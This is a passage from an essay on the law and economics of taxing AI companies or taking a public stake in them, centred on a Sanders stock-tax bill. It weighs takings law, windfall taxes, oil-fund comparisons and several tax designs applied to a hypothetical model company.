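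Mulligan (2026), in *AI distribution and Shapley value*, addresses this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It credits each contributor to a project with the amount they would add if contributors joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Suppose the public's data and the company's work together produce the model company's $200 billion profit, but neither earns anything alone. Whichever joins second adds the full $200 billion. Each is second in half the possible orders, so each deserves $100 billion.

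Each party's share depends on who counts as a contributor. If a second developer could have done the same job, the public's share rises to two-thirds, because its data is harder to replace than either developer. If there is one developer but chips count as a third essential ingredient, the developer, the chipmaker and the public each get a third. Unlike most of the public, however, the chipmaker has already been paid. Mulligan concludes that what AI companies deserve is "plausibly small", which may be right, but the formula doesn't determine who should count as a contributor.

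Vincent (2026) proposes a narrower tax that largely avoids Somin's objection. It would apply only to the part of an AI company's exceptional profit that comes from data the company did not fairly acquire. The law would presume a share, with 50% as a placeholder, and the company could reduce it by showing that licensed data produced its model's abilities. A company with $10 billion of exceptional profit would start with a taxable base of $5 billion. If it had fairly acquired half of the data that mattered, the base would fall to $2.5 billion.

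A refrigerator maker would owe nothing under this tax. But auditors would have to trace a model's abilities back to its data, which is very difficult, and decide which licences count as fair. For example, a developer that paid Stack Overflow for its archive has a licence, but the programmers who wrote the answers got nothing.

As far as acquisition goes, the comparison with a house holds in law, because past copying gives the victims a claim but does not affect the company's title. Morally, the comparison holds only partly, because AI companies have a weaker claim to everything they earn than a family has to a house it paid for. But as Furendal acknowledges, this shows only that AI companies owe fair compensation, which an ordinary tax could provide.

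### Shares, secrets and hopes

"Owning an AI company" can refer to several kinds of property, some of which are much less secure than a house.

| Asset | Protection under the Takings Clause | How the owner can lose it and receive nothing |
|---|---|---|
| House | Full | Rarely, for example if firefighters destroy it to stop a fire |
| Shares | Strong if the government acquires them | The price can fall to zero |
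| Trade secrets | Yes, where state law treats them as property | Someone publishes the secret or works it out independently |
| Model weights | Probably, as trade secrets | The company releases them or they leak |
| Patents | Unsettled | They expire, or the patent office cancels them |
| Expected profit | Almost none on its own | A competitor does better or the law changes |

The model weights may be the most valuable thing a developer has made. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains why they have so little legal protection. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come out of a mathematical process. Patents cover precisely defined inventions, but most progress in AI comes from better data, more computing power and know-how. That leaves trade secrets, which LawAI describes as information that gives a company an advantage because the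 company has kept it from competitors.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) established that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on safety data for its pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use the data when it considered rival products, and to publish some of it. The Court divided the data by date:

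| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then said | Would using or publishing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit promise to protect trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate payment |
| After September 1978 | The agency could use and publish much of it | No |

The same kind of data was therefore protected in 1975 but not in 1980. The Court explained that an owner needs more than a "unilateral expectation" that the government will keep a secret. By contrast, Congress could not avoid paying for houses by announcing that it might take any house built after 2027.

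A secret is also easy to destroy. Publishing Monsanto's data would have ended its property right, even though the data would still have been useful to the company. Similarly, a developer that lets anyone download its weights no longer has a secret in them. Unlike a house, a model can also be partly copied by asking it questions. Musser notes that rivals can train a cheaper model on an expensive one's answers and reproduce much of its behaviour.

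Courts have had few chances to apply *Monsanto* to AI. In December 2025 xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that such a general summary would reveal any trade secrets. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* lists filing dates through late July. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks xAI's case is helped by the law's coverage of models released as far back as 2022, before anyone knew of the duty. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without apparent difficulty.

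None of this makes the Sanders bill much safer, because the bill takes shares and leaves the weights with the company. These points would matter for a scheme that forced developers to publish their models. The nearest precedent is a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down, as a taking, a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to disclose their ingredients.

Shares are much more secure than secrets, but their value depends on the weakest item in the first table, the hope of future profits. The model company is losing $10 billion this year, so nearly all of its $1 trillion value rests on that hope.

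In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in Native American artifacts challenged a federal ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including ones they had acquired legally. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, noting that they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them, and that a loss of future profit was a weak basis for a takings claim. Profit depends on customers, competitors and laws, and no business has a right to keep these from changing.

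Suppose the model company's shares fall from $1,000 to $600, costing shareholders $400 billion in total. If the shares fell because a rival released a better model, the shareholders have no claim against anyone. If they fell because Congress passed a safety law that delays the company's next product, the shareholders almost certainly have no claim either. But if the government instead acquires 40% of the shares when they are worth $1,000 each, the shareholders can demand the same $400 billion in compensation. The government can therefore reduce the company's expected profits through regulation without compensating shareholders, but must pay the market price to acquire shares whose value depends on those profits.

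The price of a house also reflects some hope, since buyers pay more if they expect the area to improve. But if it doesn't improve, the family still has somewhere to live. That gives a homeowner a stronger moral claim than a shareholder, though the difference is smaller if the shareholder is an employee who accepted shares in place of salary and planned to retire on them. In law, the comparison with a house holds for a share that the government acquires, but not for the profit behind it.

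### Ordinary profit and windfalls

Some of the profit on an investment matches what the owners could have earned elsewhere for taking similar risks. Economists call this the normal return. Anything beyond it may come from skill, luck, or owning something scarce.

This distinction matters more as AI takes over work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe a possible future where taxes on wages, then on consumption, stop raising enough money. According to a summary of their research, *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they would leave the normal return alone and tax income from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets. Taxing the normal return leads investors to put their money elsewhere, whereas taxing land rent doesn't reduce the supply of land.

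It is hard to tell a normal return from a windfall. Suppose investors put $300 billion into the model company and could have averaged 10% a year on other investments, after allowing for the ones that failed. Their normal return would be $30 billion a year. If the company earned $200 billion every year, the other $170 billion would look like a windfall.

But perhaps the company had only a one-in-four chance of success when investors funded it, and would otherwise have earned nothing. To average $30 billion, it would have to earn $120 billion when it succeeds, and the windfall shrinks to $80 billion. Nobody can look up what the odds were, so the company will argue that they were very poor and the tax office will argue that success was certain.

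Mulligan would tax windfalls heavily enough that the most capable and profitable AI systems would be "taxed down to a common level of profit". An income tax discourages people from working because the government can observe their income but not their talent. Mulligan argues that the government can observe an AI system's ability and tax that directly, so the system's owner has no reason to use it less. That seems right for a system that already exists. But a developer considering whether to spend $50 billion on a better one might well decide against it if it expected no extra profit.

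Owners may have a weaker moral claim to a windfall, because they did less to earn it and would probably have made the same investment without it. But few people think the state should seize a lottery prize, because the winner bought a ticket under known rules. The United States does tax the prize. Taxing AI windfalls without seizing them seems about right too, since luck is a reason to tax a gain more heavily but a poor reason to deny that anyone owns it.

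It also matters who received the windfall. A founder who got shares at $1 has gained $999 on each one if they now trade at $1,000, but a pension fund that bought them yesterday at that price has gained nothing, because the price already included investors' expectations of future profits. If a new tax halves the share price, the pension fund loses half of what it paid, while the founder still has a gain of $499 a share.

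The price of a house can also rise sharply without any effort by its owner, for example when a city opens a metro station nearby. If the government then takes the house, it normally has to pay the higher price, and it would have to do the same for AI shares.

American law has a small exception for value that comes from the government's own property. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), a ranch was worth more because its owners had permits to graze cattle on neighboring federal land. The Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for that extra value when it took the ranch. Sanders might like to extend this exception to value that comes from public knowledge. But unlike the grazing land, the books and websites that developers used have never belonged to the government.

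The comparison therefore holds legally and morally, but it helps opponents of the bill less than they want, because if AI shareholders have a weak claim to unearned gains, many homeowners do too.

### Homes, portfolios and power

In "Property and Personhood" (1982), the law professor Margaret Jane Radin compared a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller with one stolen from the person who wore it. Insurance money makes up for the jeweller's loss but not the wearer's. A home is like the worn ring, and a share in a large company is like the jeweller's ring.

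Suppose one person has a $400,000 house and another has $400,000 in an index fund, 2% of which is invested in the model company. If the government takes half of the house, the first person loses $200,000 and perhaps a place to live. If it takes half of the model company, the second person loses $4,000 and may not notice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* is right that many ordinary Americans own shares through their pensions, but the loss to most of them would be small. The founder stands to lose much more, including control of their life's work.

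The constitutional rule compensates owners at market value, which leaves out personal attachment. This suits shareholders, who can use the money to buy similar shares, better than it suits people who lose their homes. Some states have corrected for this. Michigan's constitution, for example, requires the government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's main home. When it comes to personal attachment, the analogy between an AI company and ordinary property mostly holds legally but fails badly morally, except for a few founders and employees.

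A bigger difference is the power that ownership gives. A homeowner can keep people out of the house, but the owners of an AI company may be able to influence what millions of people read, which jobs survive and what laws a country can pass.

Furendal concludes that the most compelling case for collective ownership concerns the power a company can hold over government. A powerful company can lobby against rules it dislikes, or threaten to invest in another country until the government drops a tax. Paying everyone a dividend would not remove that power, and regulation may fail if the company is strong enough to weaken the regulator. Public ownership would give elected representatives a vote in the company's decisions.

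Furendal says only that AI could concentrate power to this degree, not that it already has. Somin replies that several companies compete for customers and new ones keep entering, while public ownership would concentrate power in politicians. He asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want a president they detest to have a say in every AI company. That is a serious warning, and Furendal accepts that a small elite could abuse state ownership in a country without real democratic control. But competition for customers doesn't settle whether power is concentrated, because companies that undercut each other's prices may still lobby together against the same tax.

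The argument also applies to fewer people than the Sanders bill does. In large companies, executives usually have more control than ordinary shareholders, and in some a founder has most of the votes. Furendal's example is Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg is chair, chief executive and controlling shareholder. Taking Zuckerberg's votes would greatly reduce his power, but taking a retired teacher's shares would not reduce anyone's power unless the government used the votes that came with them.

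American law has long treated powerful businesses differently from homes. In the 1870s, nine firms controlled Chicago's grain warehouses, which much of the Midwest's harvest had to pass through. Illinois capped their prices, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court upheld the cap because the owners had put their property to a use in which the public had an interest. Governments can also break up a monopoly without buying it. When AT&T split up in 1984, its shareholders kept their stake in the separate companies.

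The comparison between an AI company and a house fails morally when the issue is power, and legally if the government only regulates the company. It still holds legally if the government acquires the shares. This complicates Furendal's argument, which makes a stronger case for giving the public votes than for giving it income, because a stock tax is hardest to defend in court when the shares carry votes.

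### Alaska and Norway

Sanders prefers a comparison with oil, calling human knowledge "a public resource far more valuable than oil". Alaska and Norway put part of their oil money into public funds. Norway's fund is worth more than $2 trillion. Alaska's yearly dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill.

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anyone pumped it. When Alaska became a state in 1959, Congress let it choose about 100 million acres of federal land. Its choices included the area around Prudhoe Bay, where companies later found the largest oil field in North America. The companies leased the land from the state and pay it a royalty. Norway declared in 1963 that the resources under its seabed belonged to the state, several years before the first big discovery. Oil companies in both places knew when they signed that they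 would be extracting state-owned oil.

AI developers did not lease their training data from a government, as oil companies lease public oil fields. Part of the data was in the public domain, and private authors and companies held the rights to much of the rest. Calling AI a public resource in a bill doesn't change that, since the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Monsanto* that a government may not avoid paying compensation simply by declaring private property public. The comparison with oil therefore fails as a legal argument for taking shares.

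Norway's example works better as an argument for taxes, because a government does not have to own a resource to tax the profit from it. Norway owned its oil, but it also added a special tax on petroleum profits after oil prices jumped in the 1970s. The combined rate of that tax and ordinary corporate tax is now 78%.

The moral comparison with Alaska's oil fund is mixed. Oil runs out, so a fund lets later generations share in something that earlier ones used up. Knowledge remains after a company trains on it, although Furendal could argue that the web has become a poorer source. But people wrote the books and code that AI companies train on, whereas no Alaskan made the oil. In that respect, the public has a better claim to a share of AI than Alaskans have to their dividend.

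The comparison with Alaska's oil leaves open which public should benefit, because the oil is in Alaska, while the writing that trained these models came from all over the world. Sanders says that the wealth from AI must benefit humanity, but the bill would spend it on Americans, so Greg Rutkowski, who is Polish, would get nothing. Vincent thinks a single global fund would be fairest, but expects national funds that give part of their money to international projects to be more realistic. The Sanders bill would not create a global fund or set aside money for international projects.

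## Choosing and drafting a scheme: one company, five designs

Congress has to choose how to collect the money, whoever receives it. The table applies five designs to the model company, with the stock tax at two rates. By the good year, investors have put $800 billion into the company. That year it sells $100 billion of AI services, up from $40 billion this year, and has another $300 billion of revenue from products, such as medicines, that it designs with its own models.

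| Design | Year with a $10 billion loss | Year with a $200 billion profit | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% corporate tax | Nothing | $42 billion | None |
| 50% surcharge on profit above a 10% return | Nothing | $60 billion | Singles out one industry |
| 3% tax on AI revenue | $1.2 billion | $3 billion | Few payers |
| 5% stock tax | Shares worth $50 billion | $7.9 billion in dividends | Possible taking |
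| 50% stock tax | Shares worth $500 billion | $79 billion in dividends | Probable taking |
| Purchase of half the company | Shares worth $500 billion, for $500 billion in cash | $79 billion in dividends, before interest | Disputes over price |

A 10% return on $800 billion is $80 billion, so the surcharge takes half of the remaining $120 billion. Including corporate tax, the company pays $102 billion in total. Every extra $100 billion of capital it persuades the tax office to count would save it $5 billion.

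The dividend figures assume that the company pays out all $158 billion left after corporate tax and that the fund's percentage stays the same. A purchased stake would shrink if the company sold new shares to other investors.

If the government borrowed the $500 billion at 4%, it would pay $20 billion a year in interest, or $100 billion over five years without a dividend. If the company collapsed before its good year, the government would lose the whole purchase price, whereas a fund created by a stock tax would lose only shares it had received for free.

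A purchase on this scale would also be new. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 federal investment deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion. Half of the model company would cost more than 18 times that total. Buying on the open market would cost even more, because buyers who want control often pay around 30% above the market price. Compulsory purchase would mostly avoid that premium, since the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1943) that owners cannot claim an increase in value that the government's own project created.

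### Losses, deductions and foreign profits

The $42 billion from corporate tax is close to a maximum. American companies can carry losses forward indefinitely, but the losses can offset only 80% of a later year's taxable income. The model company would owe $21 billion in its good year if it had $100 billion of past losses, and $8.4 billion if it had $200 billion.

Companies can also deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, while their published accounts spread the cost over several years. If the model company bought $100 billion of chips in its good year and its accounts spread the cost over five years, its taxable income would be $80 billion below its published profit. It would have no deductions left for those chips in later years, but a company that keeps buying more chips can postpone the tax for a long time.

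Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. The model company would pay $15.8 billion on its $200 billion at Alphabet's rate and $2.8 billion at Amazon's.

Some of the profit may also end up abroad. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) warns that AI companies can transfer digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. The model company could sell the foreign rights to its models to an Irish subsidiary, which would collect fees from customers. If $100 billion of profit moved to Ireland this way, Ireland would tax it at 15%, and the United States would collect little or nothing after crediting the Irish tax.

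The tax office could argue that the subsidiary had paid too little for the models. But Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* points out that companies do not have to disclose how they value their training data, which makes a fair price hard to establish. A better remedy might be a higher American tax on foreign profits that other countries tax lightly. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief for ITEP by Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), lists several bills that would do this.

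A public fund with shares in the parent company has less to fear from these manoeuvres, because the parent owns the Irish subsidiary too.

### Separating AI from everything else

The 3% revenue tax raises only $3 billion in the good year because it leaves out the $300 billion from medicines and other products. Congress could count those products as AI revenue, but then it would have to tax every drug company that uses AI or explain why it taxed only this one.

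The company could shrink the $100 billion as well. Suppose its medicines business pays its AI business $20 billion a year for access to the models, and the company cuts that price to $1 billion. The tax falls by $570 million, though nothing else has changed. Tax authorities normally ask what an unrelated customer would have paid, but a company that keeps its best model for internal use has no such customer for it.

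To solve this, the U.S. Senate bill behind Sanders's fund would make mixed companies split off their AI business before the tax applies. But the same model weights may be essential to both halves, and shareholders would want as much value as possible on the untaxed side. A 90-day deadline leaves the government little time to check how the company divided itself.

The boundary is hard to draw even for electricity, which is easy to measure. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity that runs a search engine counts as AI use if the search results later help to train a model.

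Companies already count tokens for billing, which makes them look simpler to tax. But as Wamhoff and colleagues explain, different models divide the same prompt into different numbers of tokens, and a developer can change its method. Irwin and colleagues would therefore charge a percentage of the bill, so a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens is ten cents. The count then matters much less, but the token tax becomes very like a sales tax, and customers who use a free chatbot would pay nothing.

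### What the company is worth

A 5% cash tax on the model company's value would be $50 billion. If the company were unlisted and its appraiser valued it at $700 billion, the bill would fall to $35 billion, so both sides would have good reason to litigate for years. The share price from the latest funding round would not settle the dispute, because late investors often buy preferred shares, which pay out first if the company does badly. An ordinary share may be worth less than that price.

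A stock tax avoids the argument over valuation, because a 5% stake requires 52.6 million new shares at either valuation. The company never owes a sum in dollars, which makes the tax easier to administer but also makes it vulnerable in court.

The Senate bill still relies on valuations to set payouts. The Treasury must value unlisted companies at least once a year, using the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Congress may spend 5% of the fund's value annually, or $25 billion if the fund holds half of the model company, but no payment may require the fund to sell shares. In a year without dividends, the fund could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and have almost no cash.

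### When a tax discourages investment

Suppose the model company considers a $50 billion data centre that should earn 15%, or $7.5 billion a year. The investment raises the company's exempt profit by $5 billion, and the surcharge takes half of the other $2.5 billion. The company keeps $6.25 billion, a return of 12.5%. If investors require 10%, the project still goes ahead.

A revenue tax can make a company drop a worthwhile service. If the company spends $98 to provide something it sells for $100, a 3% tax turns a $2 profit into a $1 loss. This matters most for young companies with thin margins.

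The surcharge also discourages investment if the government shares in profits but not in losses. Suppose a start-up's only project costs $50 billion and has an even chance of making $15 billion or losing $5 billion. Its average profit is $5 billion, exactly the required 10% return. The start-up owes $5 billion if the project succeeds, half of its profit above the exempt $5 billion, and gets nothing back if it fails. That cuts its average return to 5%, so investors won't fund it.

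Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a tax aimed only at returns above the normal level has to treat gains and losses alike, which is difficult in practice. In the example, the government would have to pay the failed start-up $5 billion, and Congress is unlikely to approve such a payment to an AI company. Letting companies carry losses forward with interest has nearly the same effect, provided they survive long enough to use them. Loss relief is therefore more than a loophole, even though it delays the public's revenue.

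With a one-off stock tax, the worry is that investors would expect the government to do it again. Korinek and Lockwood consider an unexpected tax on existing capital impractical for this reason, although they find that it does better in their model than a continuing tax on its normal return. A tax that came as a complete surprise would not discourage investments that companies had already made. But Sanders's promise to tax only once would be hard to believe, particularly as the bill also takes half of all later share issues.

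### Does AI need its own tax?

In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Bunn and Muresianu (2026) argue that it doesn't. They work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours low rates and broad tax bases. The early United States relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect them at ports and distilleries. Better technology later made it possible to tax income in general, and Bunn and Muresianu regard a token tax as a step backwards.

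They also doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment. American employers made about 63 million hires in 2025, and a similar number of workers left their jobs. These figures show labour market turnover, but not whether a translator who loses work to AI will find another job at the same pay.

Their point about spending is stronger. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, helped few of those eligible, partly because it was hard to prove what had caused a layoff. A fund for victims of AI would have the same problem, whereas workers can claim ordinary unemployment insurance without proving why their jobs were cut.

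Bunn and Muresianu expect investors in AI companies to pay tax when they sell their shares. Many will, but pension funds and most foreign investors are generally exempt. A founder who sells a 10% stake in the model company could owe about $24 billion. Wamhoff and colleagues explain that if the founder keeps the shares until death, the income tax on that gain disappears, although estate tax may still apply.

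The two think tanks also disagree about whether the tax code favours machines over workers. Wamhoff and colleagues at ITEP compare a $500,000 machine that a business pays for over ten years with a worker who earns $500,000 over the same period. The business deducts the machine's full price at once, which cuts its first-year tax by $105,000, while deducting the worker's wages saves it $10,500 a year. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* argues that deducting the full price at once merely puts equipment on the same footing as wages. That is right if the business buys the machine with its own cash, because it takes the deduction when it spends the money. ITEP has the better argument if the business buys on credit, because the deduction comes years before most of the payments and the interest is usually deductible too.

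In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for Brookings and the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel worry more about federal debt. Official projections show it rising from 101% of GDP now to 175% in 2056. Gordon and Patel use scenarios from Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner's *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), which vary AI's effects on productivity, jobs, wages, inequality and returns to capital. In these scenarios, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, so debt still reaches about 126% of GDP in the best case.

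Debt falls most in the scenario where workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below today's level. Gordon and Patel conclude that better taxation of capital income would do more than any AI tax. They also point out that an AI tax can't both slow AI much and raise a lot of money, because slowing AI shrinks the tax base.

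The amounts support them. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill that would charge data centres a cent per kilowatt-hour and raise $1.76 billion a year nationwide. The surcharge would collect about $60 billion from the model company alone in its good year, which is 34 times as much but only about 0.2% of American GDP.

Congress could avoid both a weak general tax and a narrow AI tax by applying the surcharge to every large company that earns more than 10% on its capital. The model company would still owe $60 billion, and nobody would have to define AI or defend singling out one industry. Many profitable companies outside AI would also pay, and they would lobby against the surcharge.

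### Consumption first, capital later

Korinek and Lockwood ask what the best tax system would be if AI could eventually do almost all work. Their mathematical model balances the benefits of sharing income more equally against the activity that taxes discourage. The most that any tax on wages can raise falls towards zero as labour's share of the economy does. Irwin and colleagues reproduce the formula for this maximum, which is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of GDP, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, cutting labour's share from 60% to 20% lowers the maximum from 46% of GDP to 18%.

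In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely on taxes on consumption while people remain the main consumers. A tax on a family's chatbot subscription fits this approach, but a factory's use of the same chatbot should be exempt because taxing it would discourage production. They compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek serves unpaid on Anthropic's economic advisory council, but the company had no say in the article.

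Exempting sales to businesses would reduce the tax's revenue. If businesses bought $70 billion of the model company's $100 billion of AI services, a 3% tax on the remaining $30 billion would raise $900 million instead of $3 billion. Customers would probably bear much of the tax, as with a VAT.

In a more distant future, AI systems might own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they earned. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to managing a fish stock, where a larger catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on this capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. The best rate rises to about 11% with a 20% return on capital and different assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption. On $1 trillion of capital, the two rates would raise $40 billion and $110 billion a year. An American version of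 the tax might have to satisfy the apportionment rule, unless Congress could present it as a tax on doing business.

### Before or after the profits appear

If Congress waits, it will know which companies became rich and won't burden the ones that failed. But by then the winners will have much more money to spend on lobbying, and a tax on their past gains could conflict with the limits on retroactive taxation.

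*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds, using an economic model, that the government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual ones. But a legislature can't observe when workers begin to consider switching, and official statistics would show the change late.

Congress could avoid much of the problem by passing the surcharge now, to take effect when profits exceed the threshold. The surcharge would raise nothing from the model company this year, but investors would know the terms before they put in more money. It would in effect be a compulsory windfall clause. On a $200 billion profit, it would raise $60 billion, compared with $0.8 billion under the voluntary version.

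A later Congress could repeal it before the money arrived. A public fund that pays dividends may be harder to abolish, because people notice when the payments stop. In 1999, about 83% of Alaska's voters rejected a plan to use some of their fund's earnings for state spending. Early shares also give the public some insurance, since their value rises if AI takes over much of the economy and wage taxes bring in little revenue.

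### Cash, stock and votes

Congress can build such a fund without a stock tax. It could raise $50 billion from a general tax on profits or capital gains and use the money to buy 5% of the model company. The company's shareholders would receive full value, so they would have no takings claim, and the tax would still redistribute wealth. However, the model company has no profit this year, so it would contribute nothing at first, and profitable companies such as Alphabet would pay for most of the stake.

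If Congress instead let companies pay a cash tax in shares, it might want to reserve a right to demand shares whenever it thought a company's valuation was too low. That would discourage low valuations, but it would also make the design harder to defend, because companies would lose the choice between paying in cash and paying in shares.

Voting shares cause practical problems as well as legal ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right American Action Forum, warns that Sanders's fund would put directors with the same official goals on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids the fund to coordinate competitors, but coordination would be hard to distinguish from six boards independently following identical instructions. The critique goes too far in calling common ownership of rivals generally illegal, since index funds own shares in most large competitors. But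 index funds don't normally choose directors to carry out a shared programme.

Non-voting shares avoid this, but they protect founders' control. A founder with 60% of the model company would keep 60% of the votes after a 50% non-voting stock tax, while the founder's claim on profits fell to 30%. That is a bad result if Congress is mainly worried about one person's power. The fund's shares could stay non-voting while the government holds them and gain votes when it sells them to private investors. This would gradually weaken the founder's control and help the fund get a full price.

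Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax bill by simple majority through budget reconciliation, which avoids the 60 votes the Senate usually needs to end debate. Senators can object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A cash surcharge should qualify, but rules about board seats and directors' duties probably would not.

### If a court rejects part of the law

Drafters often add a severability clause to ask courts to leave the rest of a law in force if they strike down one part. The clause would help preserve a bill's revenue tax if a court objected only to its token tax, on free-speech grounds.

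It would not solve the main problem with a stock tax, which is that if shareholders won a takings claim, Congress could end up having bought half of the model company for $500 billion without voting to spend the money. The statute would need to require that, if a court orders compensation, the fund return the shares and a cash tax apply from then on. The fund should not sell or vote its shares until the case is over. The government might still owe something for the period when it held the shares, because the Supreme Court ruled in *First English v. Los Angeles County* (1987) that owners can claim compensation for a temporary taking.

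Congress has written such a fallback before. A 1985 law gave the head of a congressional agency a role in automatic spending cuts and included a second procedure in case the courts struck down that role. The Supreme Court did so in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the second procedure took effect.

Wamhoff and colleagues recommend something similar for unrealized gains. They want Congress to tax wealthy shareholders on the yearly rise in the value of their listed shares, but they admit that this faces legal challenges and propose a stronger corporate tax as a backup. Both taxes should be in force together, since a backup passed only after the first tax was struck down would miss several years of profits.

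### Amending the Constitution

Congress could also propose an amendment allowing it to tax wealth without apportionment or to collect stock without compensation. This would take a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Or the legislatures of 34 states could call for a convention to propose amendments, though this has never happened. The president can't veto an amendment, but 38 states must ratify it either way.

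In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans thought AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund. Even if that support lasted, 13 states could block an amendment, and the 13 least populous contain less than 5% of the population.

Congress proposed the Sixteenth Amendment in 1909, and the states ratified it in less than four years. But in 1924, after the Supreme Court had struck down the tax on businesses that employed children, Congress proposed an amendment to let it regulate child labour, and too few states ratified it. Congress eventually regulated child labour by ordinary statute in 1938, once the Court had changed its view of federal power.

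The wording would be difficult too. An amendment that exempted every tax paid in property from the Takings Clause would allow Congress to demand half of a family's house. One that covered only AI companies would need a definition of AI that courts could still apply decades later, since Congress could not easily correct it. An amendment limited to apportionment would be simpler. It would let Congress tax the value of AI shares in cash at a single national rate, without changing homeowners' or shareholders' protection against takings.
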